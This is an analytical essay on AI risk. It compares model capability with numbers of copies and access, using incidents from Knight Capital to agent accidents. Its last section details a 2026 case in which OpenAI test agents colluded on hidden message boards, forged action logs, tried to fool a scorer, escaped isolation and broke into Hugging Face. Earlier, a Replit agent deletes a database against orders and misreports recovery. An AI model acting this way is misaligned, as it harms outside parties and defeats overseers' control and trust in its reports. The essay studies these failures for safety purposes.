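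Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had no automatic pause on 1 August 2012. One of its programs divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The regulator's order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using one of the program's functions but didn't delete it. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped this function when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven servers but missed an eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened, that setting switched on the old function on the eighth server, and it kept sending orders because it couldn't detect when a customer's order was complete.

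The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. While trying to fix the problem, its staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

Knight already had the information it needed. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody acted on them. Another part of the system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected it to anything that could stop the orders. At that morning's average pace, Knight would have passed the limit in about a second. A working limit would have made the loss trivial, and a second technician checking the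 installation could have prevented it. A capable AI system might have understood the emails, but it would have needed permission to stop trading.

The Knight failure fits Perrow's account of accidents in complex, fast-moving systems, because the attempted repair spread the fault. The market recovered quickly from both events, but Knight lost its independence within a year.

### Scale: Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did its damage slowly. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. That averages roughly A$4,000 per person.

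The scheme looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took their income for a whole year and spread it evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She would then receive a demand to repay money she had been entitled to.

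An official inquiry found that the Robodebt scheme produced inaccurate results and broke social security law's rules for calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In his statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the inquiry's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The government stopped averaging incomes after people took it to court. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

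Robodebt used yearly averages to calculate debts, although a yearly average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Officials had more than four years to notice this mistake, so the machine's speed wasn't to blame. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) has a section on the lawyers, tribunal, ombudsman and information commissioner who might have ended the scheme but did not or could not. A more capable system might have flagged the mistake, but anyone who has done casual work could have pointed it out too, and a government that paid so little attention to people might not have acted on a machine's warning. Requiring an official to find evidence of each fortnight's earnings before demanding money would have prevented most of the false debts. It would also have made the scheme much slower and more expensive, which is probably why nobody required it.

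The government couldn't undo all of the harm by returning the money. The inquiry heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after learning of debts the scheme had raised.

### Access: the CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows machines the program runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small file to help the program recognise new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike reported the following month that the file caused the program to look for a 21st item in a list of 20. This error crashed computers, which then restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again.

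The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed, which was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines but included many in airlines, hospitals and banks. A machine that kept crashing often couldn't download the repair, so staff had to delete the file by hand, one machine at a time. Nearly all the machines were working again within about ten days. By then Delta Air Lines had cancelled some 7,000 flights, and the insurance company Parametrix had estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

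If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of these machines first and waited, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases such files in stages and lets customers delay them. Better checking would also have worked, because CrowdStrike's program for checking these files had its own fault and passed the bad one. A good coding model could plausibly have found the mismatch between 20 items and 21, so in this case either more ability or a tighter limit on the release might have prevented the outage.

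### Ordinary agents in 2025 and 2026

The publicly known accidents with everyday AI agents have been far smaller. But these agents are much more capable than a worm or an averaging rule, so it is easier to ask whether an even more capable model would have avoided the mistake.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 business executives, and then told him that he couldn't get the data back, though he was able to recover it. A model that followed instructions more reliably would have left the database alone. Replit began automatically separating the databases that agents use for development from the live ones, a remedy that doesn't depend on the model.

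An accident with Google's Gemini CLI that same month was more clearly a failure of ability. A user named Anuraag Gupta asked the agent to move some files into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder, didn't check, and tried to move the files there anyway. Each file overwrote the one before it. The agent needed permission to move files to do the task, but a more careful model would have checked that the folder existed first. A rule against overwriting files would also have saved them.

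The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage the previous December. Engineers had let it work on a problem in a live system, and it decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment. Customers in part of China lost access to a tool for tracking their spending on Amazon's cloud services. Amazon blamed the engineer's overly broad permissions, not the AI, and began requiring a second person to review this kind of access. It had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, but so would an agent that better understood how its plan would affect customers.

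These three cases can't show how often agents cause accidents, because nobody reports the runs in which nothing goes wrong. They do suggest that tighter permissions protect against more kinds of mistakes than a better model does. An agent with no access to a live database can't delete it, whatever mistake it makes, whereas a better model that has access still needs to avoid each mistake.

### Recoverable or lucky

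None of these systems adapted to the people repairing the damage. Before releasing his worm, Morris had planned for defenders who would give it false answers, but the worm couldn't change once the university teams found another way to stop it. Slammer always sent its messages to the same numbered port, so one simple filter could block them. Knight's servers would have kept making the same mistake until someone disconnected them, but they did nothing to prevent that.

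On one reading, people can recover from the damage simple systems do because these systems repeat themselves, so a repair that works on one machine works on the rest. Their activity also tends to expose them. The Morris worm might have gone undetected for longer if it hadn't overloaded its hosts, and Slammer sent so many messages that it slowed its own growth. To do lasting damage, a system would have to detect the repairs and work around them, which takes something closer to the planning ability that the capability view emphasizes.

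The other reading is that society has been lucky. Computer experts told the GAO that, with small changes, the Morris worm could have erased files or stayed hidden for weeks while altering them. Nicholas Weaver, who helped analyse Slammer, said in an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of the machines it infected. Moore and colleagues add that a worm that went quiet after ten minutes might have taken hours or days to identify, and would have left attackers with thousands of machines to use later. A person could have written any of these changes in advance, so the worms would have needed no more intelligence.

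The harm these systems do also depends on what they are connected to. Slammer reached the emergency call centre in Bellevue because someone had put the centre on a network with vulnerable machines, not because anyone chose to attack it. Twenty-one years later, CrowdStrike's file crashed more than a hundred times as many computers as Slammer infected, through a channel that the computers' owners had deliberately opened.

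The absence of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from simple automation since 1988 is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Even if the chance of one had been as high as 7.5 percent a year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of getting through 38 years without one. The real annual chance is probably far lower, but the record alone can't establish that, and the early years are a poor guide to today's risk because the world now relies on computers for so much more.

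The argument that we have been lucky so far gives good reason to think simple systems could do far more damage than they have, but weaker reason to think the damage would be permanent. Even if Slammer had erased every machine it infected, people could have rebuilt them, and the worm could not have adapted to what they did.

In June 2017 attackers used an update to Ukrainian accounting software to release NotPetya, a worm that made the computers it infected unusable. It spread to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. To do so it needed a copy of the records that control who can use its network, and NotPetya had wiped nearly every copy. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that the only surviving one was in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to take the machine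 offline.

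## Whether more copies can make up for less ability

The Slammer worm needed only one exploit because every machine it infected had the same flaw. Breaking into a well-run company takes many different steps, and a mediocre AI agent will usually get stuck on one of them. But its owner can run it thousands of times, and perhaps only one run has to succeed. If running more copies can make up for less skill, limiting the most capable models will do little good while anyone can run weaker ones in bulk. Otherwise, many weak agents are much less dangerous than one strong agent.

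### The exchange rate

Suppose each try at a task succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. All N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When the chance p that a single try succeeds is small, an even chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p tries. If an agent is half as likely to succeed, its owner needs twice as many copies. Copies are cheap, so the owner may be able to afford this, depending on how fast p shrinks as tasks get longer.

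METR has the most useful data on this, because it tests models on tasks that it has also timed people doing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sums up each model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule to explain the results. An agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work that a person would need, so its chance of success decays like a radioactive material:

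p = 0.5^(T/h)

Here T is the length of the task and h is the agent's time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord thought this was what one would expect if a long task is a series of short ones and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

| Task | Time horizon | Chance per try | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
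| 20 hours | 2 hours | About 1 in 1,000 | 710 |
| 20 hours | 4 hours | 1 in 32 | 22 |
| 100 hours | 2 hours | About 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 780 trillion |

A company could easily run 710 copies, so more copies can make up for a short time horizon on the 20-hour task. They can't on the 100-hour task, because even if 300 million copies, the population Karnofsky imagined, each tried once, the chance that any of them would succeed would be about one in 4 million.

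Under this rule, doubling the time horizon helps as much as running 32 times as many copies on the 20-hour task, and more than 30 million times as many on the 100-hour task. The rule supports the capability view more strongly as tasks get longer.

### How fast success really falls

Ord no longer thinks the rule is right. It implies that the tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, but METR found them to be four to six times shorter. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

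p = 0.5^((T/h)^k)

Ord's original rule, a constant failure rate, is the case where k is 1, and if k is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and people at about 0.37. This finding persuaded Ord to drop the constant failure rate and take 0.6 as a typical value of k in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

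METR's own curve falls more slowly still on very long tasks. It can be written as p = 1/(1 + (T/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls. A β of 1 is close to the values that Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, estimates for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The three curves give very different answers about how many tries an even chance would take:

| Task and time horizon | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve (β = 1) |
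|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours, 2-hour horizon | 710 | 11 | 8 |
| 20 hours, 4-hour horizon | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 hours, 2-hour horizon | About 780 trillion | About 970 | About 35 |

So the claim that no number of copies could manage the 100-hour task holds only if the failure rate is constant. Hamilton found that the other two curves fit the data about equally well, and that there are too few results on very long tasks to choose between them.

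All these curves describe averages over many tasks, so they don't show how much extra copies would help. Suppose an agent succeeds in one of every 16 attempts at 20-hour tasks. If it has a 1 in 16 chance at each task, a hundred copies will almost certainly complete any given task. But if it always succeeds at one task in 16 and always fails at the others, a hundred copies will complete no more tasks than one copy would.

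METR's data show a good deal of this second pattern. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when METR ran a model on the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. Independent runs would have done so in only about 60 percent.

Zhao also shows that differences between tasks could produce the flatter curves even if the failure rate were constant within every task, because the easier tasks would keep the average success rate up. In the repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. For five leading models in one of METR's two data releases, Zhao found signs that failure becomes more likely, but only under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. A particular 100-hour task may therefore be almost as hopeless for a weak agent as Ord first calculated, even if the average 100-hour task isn't.

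### Repeated tries in practice

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let weak models try the same problems up to 10,000 times to see whether repetition could make up for less ability. In one experiment, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct tried to fix real faults in published software. It fixed 15.9 percent of them with one try each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-try result at the time was 43 percent, from a system built on two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five tries with the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one try with GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price.

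Extra tries helped much less than they would have if tries were independent and had the same chance of success on every problem. With a 15.9 percent chance of fixing any fault on each try, the DeepSeek model would have fixed 58 percent of faults in five tries and practically all of them in 250. It actually fixed 30 percent and 56 percent. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent of competitive programming problems in one try and 7.1 percent in 10,000, when equal chances would have taken it to about 86 percent. The older Pythia models solved none of those problems in 10,000 tries each. Current models are far more capable, but there are presumably harder tasks on which they would also fail after that many tries.

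Someone also has to recognise the successful try. Brown and colleagues could run automatic tests on each software repair, but they had no such check for mathematical word problems. When they raised the number of tries from 100 to 10,000, the share of these problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. They then tried to pick out the right answers, either by taking the most common answer or by having another model score them. At best, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.50 to 41.41 percent, so both methods missed most of the additional correct answers.

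Extra copies are much more useful for causing harm when it is easy to check whether an attempt has worked. When an agent tries passwords or looks for a way into a computer, success is obvious at once. Someone who asks a thousand copies for a way to make a dangerous virus gets a thousand plans, and may need a laboratory and great skill to find out which of them work. The only real way to test a plan to take control of a country may be to carry it out.

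### Getting caught

Failed attempts can also alert the people under attack. Suppose an attacker's agents try one after another, defenders catch each failed try with probability q, and catching one ends the whole campaign. A try can succeed, which has probability p. It can fail and give the campaign away, which has probability (1 − p)q. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the next agent tries, which only postpones the outcome. The chance that success comes first is therefore:

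P(success before detection) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If the failure rate is constant over the 20-hour task and defenders catch one failure in a hundred, agents with a 2-hour horizon have about a 9 percent chance of succeeding before one is caught. Agents with a 4-hour horizon have about a 76 percent chance. The weaker agents usually get caught first because they need about a thousand tries per success, while the defenders catch one after about a hundred failures on average.

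The formula doesn't include N because it already assumes an unlimited supply of agents, so adding more can't raise the weaker agents' 9 percent. The attacker can raise it only by using agents that are more capable or harder to notice, and the defenders can lower it by noticing more. If the defenders caught one failure in ten, the two figures would fall to about 1 percent and 24 percent. This result also depends heavily on the curve. With a falling failure rate (k = 0.6) and defenders who caught one failure in a hundred, even the weaker agents would win about 87 percent of the time.

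Having more agents becomes useful again if the attacker can launch them all at once and they finish before anyone responds. It also helps more if catching one doesn't stop the others, for example because unrelated groups are running them. But thousands of simultaneous attempts may be easier to notice than one.

### A simulated attack on a company

AISI has built a test called The Last Ones, which is about as long as the 20-hour task and simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports how far recent models had got at each point in runs of up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). These results let us compare the effect of using more tokens with the effect of using a better model.

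Both the number of tokens and the model's ability mattered. The models kept making progress as they used more tokens, and AISI thinks Mythos Preview would have got further with more than 100 million. But with the same token limit, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of its ten runs. AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six runs out of ten, and GPT-5.5 finished in three.

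AISI adds that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. In this test, then, extra spending seems to help the owner of a weak model less than the owner of a strong one.

The results for cheaper models support the same conclusion. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Opus 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. An attacker could buy about 71 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, but V4-Pro didn't get as far as either of the other models.

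It isn't clear what those 71 runs would achieve. They would get no further than one run if V4-Pro always gets stuck in the same place, but one of them might get through if the sticking point varies. AISI's ten runs per model are too few to tell, since a model with a one in ten chance of finishing would fail all ten about 35 percent of the time. Giving one run a larger budget also differs from running more copies, because an agent can learn from its mistakes within a run, while separate copies start afresh unless someone connects them.

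The simulated company had no defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In the detection formula, q was zero, which is the best possible case for repeated tries. If defenders had caught half the failed runs, a model that succeeds three times in ten would have succeeded before detection 46 percent of the time, and one that succeeds six times in ten would have done so 75 percent of the time.

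### Agents that work together

Copies can also divide a task, which might let a group do something that none of its members could do alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using 260 combinations of model, team and task. The tasks covered web research, financial analysis, software repair and three other kinds of work. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with.

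On average the teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but the results varied widely by task. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better at financial analysis, because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by as much as 70 percent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the item in three steps. The teams split these steps into separate jobs and spent much of their budget sending each other messages.

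Kim and colleagues found no clear effect of the number of agents after accounting for other factors. More capable models did better, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors tested. Their firmest finding was that teams help less when a single agent is already good at the task. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, adding agents tended to lower performance.

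The experiment shows that a group of agents isn't automatically more capable than its members, and that the nature of the task matters more than the size of the group. It can't show that extra copies are useless, because it only tested how to divide a fixed budget, and an attacker running a thousand copies would normally spend more than an attacker running one. Token use also limits groups that divide the work. On the web-building tasks in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, and larger groups used more per agent.

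### Persuading many people a little

Having more copies helps much more when every small success counts. A long attack may achieve nothing unless one agent completes every step, but an agent that slightly changes a thousand people's opinions has achieved something even if it fails with everyone else.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much AI models can change people's opinions and what makes some models better at it. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36 to 42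 percent of the effect remained.

A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasion. Persuasion differed by 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

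The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points. For a campaigner who wants the largest total change in opinion, using a model trained with ten times as much computation would therefore help only as much as holding about 14 percent more conversations. The campaigner is more likely to be limited by how many people are willing to talk than by the model's ability. By contrast, on the 20-hour task, under a constant failure rate, doubling an agent's time horizon helped as much as running 32 times as many copies.

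In one of the experiments, the researchers also had a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn of a conversation. A second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, then picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older and much larger GPT-4o. Here more tries did make up for less ability, because the second model was good enough at recognising a persuasive reply.

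Overall, the experiment is evidence against general capability being the main source of danger from mass persuasion. The model's own ability still matters a good deal, since special training made models better at this particular task. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI can now also do better than skilled human persuaders in written conversations. But slightly changing many people's opinions can't replace every kind of persuasion, such as getting a password from one careful engineer.

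### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive result so far from a large group of agents came in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. They proved that the standard equations for fluid flow allow a fluid's speed to grow without limit in a finite time, even when the force acting on it is smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working at the same time found the proof about 88 hours after the company launched the first one. They sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. If all 10,000 had worked for the whole period, they would have done about a hundred years of work.

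The model's ability may explain some of this success. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the company switched them to an improved version partway through. OpenAI chose to try the problem partly because the new model had done so well on the company's tests. It didn't report giving the same problem to 10,000 copies of a weaker model, or to one copy of the strong model for longer, so we can't tell how much of the success came from using many copies.

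Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. That is at most 5,000 hours of agent time, against up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. This is a slight hint that the strong model can solve a famous problem with a much smaller group, though no one has shown that it can do so alone.

The agents also had help from people. OpenAI's staff gave them the Euler result, moved agents from other problems, and used the company's coding tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the solution relied heavily on a method that mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

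Mathematics suits large numbers of agents unusually well. A computer can check a finished proof, so one success among thousands of failures is easy to recognise. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, and nobody is trying to catch the agents. OpenAI also set different groups to work on different approaches, which made them less likely to all fail in the same way. Few ways of attacking people have all these advantages. Looking for flaws in a program comes close, because an attacker can run a copy on their own computers and test each suspected flaw without anyone noticing.

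The number of agents that people can run is growing quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for total computing capacity. Suppose a group could run 154 tries at the 20-hour task, using agents with a 2-hour time horizon. With a constant failure rate, its chance of at least one success would be about 14 percent. A year's growth would allow about 710 tries and raise the chance to about 50 percent. If the group instead stayed at 154 tries but its agents' time horizon doubled to 4 hours, the chance would be about 99 percent.

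AISI estimated in February 2026 that time horizons on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or about two and a half times a year. With a falling failure rate (k = 0.6), one doubling would multiply the chance of success per try by only about 2.6, so having 4.6 times as many copies would help more than one doubling but less than a year's improvement at that rate.

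## The 2026 Hugging Face attack as a test case

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, although nobody had told them to. Both sides can cite the attack as evidence, because the agents were highly capable and OpenAI was running them unattended, in large numbers and with its usual safeguards switched off. Two detailed investigations let us ask what would have happened if OpenAI had changed only one of these conditions.

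### What the agents did

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each agent was supposed to have no contact with the others or with the internet.

Many of the tasks were impossible because nobody could have used the flaw as the instructions required. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some found they could leave messages for one another on a shared system. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.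 The three investigators were working for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They didn't submit the answers, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. They spent the following days trying to fool that scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could have had full marks on the first night.

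Hundreds of agents joined projects to do this. One agent with an unusually large budget sent roughly a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. The investigators found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, and all of these entries were small, obvious tests.

Other agents searched Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations, for information about the scorer. One found working login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and on 11 July agents got into the company's internal systems. About 700 agents eventually took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. In the reasoning they wrote out before acting, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined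 because they expected the results to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's network in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company had found no sign that they had altered its public models and data. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that they were its own.

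### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and limited their questions to how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their findings. The investigators acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

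The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have made those agents' work look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

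OpenAI's account covers the training and the safeguards, but the company has an interest in presenting the attack as a rare accident whose causes it has dealt with. Wijk and colleagues didn't check that account. They also couldn't rerun the incident with one thing changed, because OpenAI had locked away the main model involved.

### The model and the way OpenAI ran it

That model was built for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on it, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents.

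Some of the training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it, and was rewarded. When OpenAI reviewed the training, it found that this kind of cheating had become more common as training went on, and so had attempts to probe systems that were off limits. Agents had been leaving one another messages on improvised boards since May. The rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as sharing forbidden data, increased sharply.

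These are changes in propensity, but persistence is hard to separate from capability. The research model treated OpenAI's limits as another obstacle, at least when it had an impossible task and a lot of time. MIRI's argument about long tasks predicts roughly this behavior.

The 5 percent figure depends partly on how many Sol agents OpenAI launched, so it doesn't show that Sol was much better behaved. Sol produced about a tenth of the transcripts that the investigators collected by searching for agents that had used the board. One Sol agent repeated an attack that another agent had devised and ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine. So a model much like the one customers were already using could carry out at least part of the Hugging Face attack once its safeguards were off.

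Several of OpenAI's choices about how to run the agents contributed to the attack. It launched "tens of thousands" of them, so even uncommon behaviour could involve hundreds. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 percent used the board. The agents shared a system that didn't keep their activity separate. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at full effort. It didn't monitor the agents' reasoning live in these tests.

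Impossible tasks gave the agents their motive. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were again using a board, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the shared system until it failed. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the system and blocked the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Those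 in charge of incident response hadn't understood why the messages mattered.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* applies Perrow's term "normal accident" to these events, but the term only partly fits. The interactions were complex in his sense, since a service for installing software had connected thousands of tests that OpenAI thought were separate. However, the system wasn't tightly coupled, because the trouble built up over weeks and OpenAI had plenty of time to stop and think.

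### Changing one thing at a time

A much weaker model would probably not have got into Hugging Face. The attack depended on a few agents finding what hundreds of others had missed. One found the credentials and later the first way in, and another was the first to run commands there. Less able agents would have made such discoveries less often, just as older models did far worse in Palisade's replication experiment.

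But a weaker model might also have tried to cheat more. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when their tasks were harder, and a weaker model would find more of the tasks hard. Nobody has tested how much weaker the model would have had to be. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, covers incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic and raises the question of whether the leading companies have crossed a shared capability threshold. The timing fits that idea, but it would also fit if the companies had started giving their agents longer tasks and more freedom at about the same time.

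OpenAI ran thousands of agents, so agents could work as a group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a much longer run. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't observe what the scorer does next, but agents on the board arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after their own runs had ended.

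Other agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. Some recruited others, seeking out agents with little budget left and pressing them to take part. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while giving the rest useful information. But the agent that first proposed collecting information about the scorer abandoned its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

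This is strong evidence that the group could do things its members couldn't. A lone agent has only one run, so it can't sacrifice that run and then use what it learned. The finding therefore doesn't depend much on whether the AI readers exaggerated how well the agents worked together. But these milestones came from the projects to fool the scorer, and the agents never found a general way to do that. The investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

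The evidence about the break-in itself is more mixed. On 9 July two agents independently got past the first layer of their isolation, and the second then reached the internet. OpenAI attributes the main chain of actions inside Hugging Face to a single instance of the research model. That instance had access to what the others had posted, so its success doesn't show what it could have done alone. It does suggest that one exceptional agent might have managed a smaller break-in, though an agent picked at random from the tens of thousands almost certainly wouldn't have.

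An invented example separates the effect of numbers from the effect of communication. Suppose a break-in requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 500 chance of making any one of them:

| Who is trying | Chance of getting all three discoveries |
|---|---|
| One agent | 1 in 125 million |
| 500 agents that can't communicate | 1 in 250,000 |
| 500 agents that share their discoveries | 1 in 4 |
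| 500 agents that share, each a tenth as likely to make a discovery | 1 in 1,200 |
| 5 agents that share | 1 in 1 million |

If agents can communicate, three of them can make one discovery each, so no single agent has to make all three. This improves the group's chances far more than adding copies that can't communicate. Ability still matters a great deal, since a group of weaker agents does about 300 times worse. The example probably understates the importance of exceptional agents, because making one discovery may leave an agent better placed to make the next, as it did for the agent that found the credentials.

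Real isolation would have prevented the attack almost by definition, but OpenAI wrongly believed that it had isolated the agents. After it rebuilt the shared system on 6 July, agents reached the internet again within about two days, through a previously unknown flaw. This supports the claim that limits become less effective as capability rises, because closing the known routes would probably have stopped a less able model. OpenAI later removed the shared system from these tests, which closed a whole category of routes without requiring it to find each flaw first.

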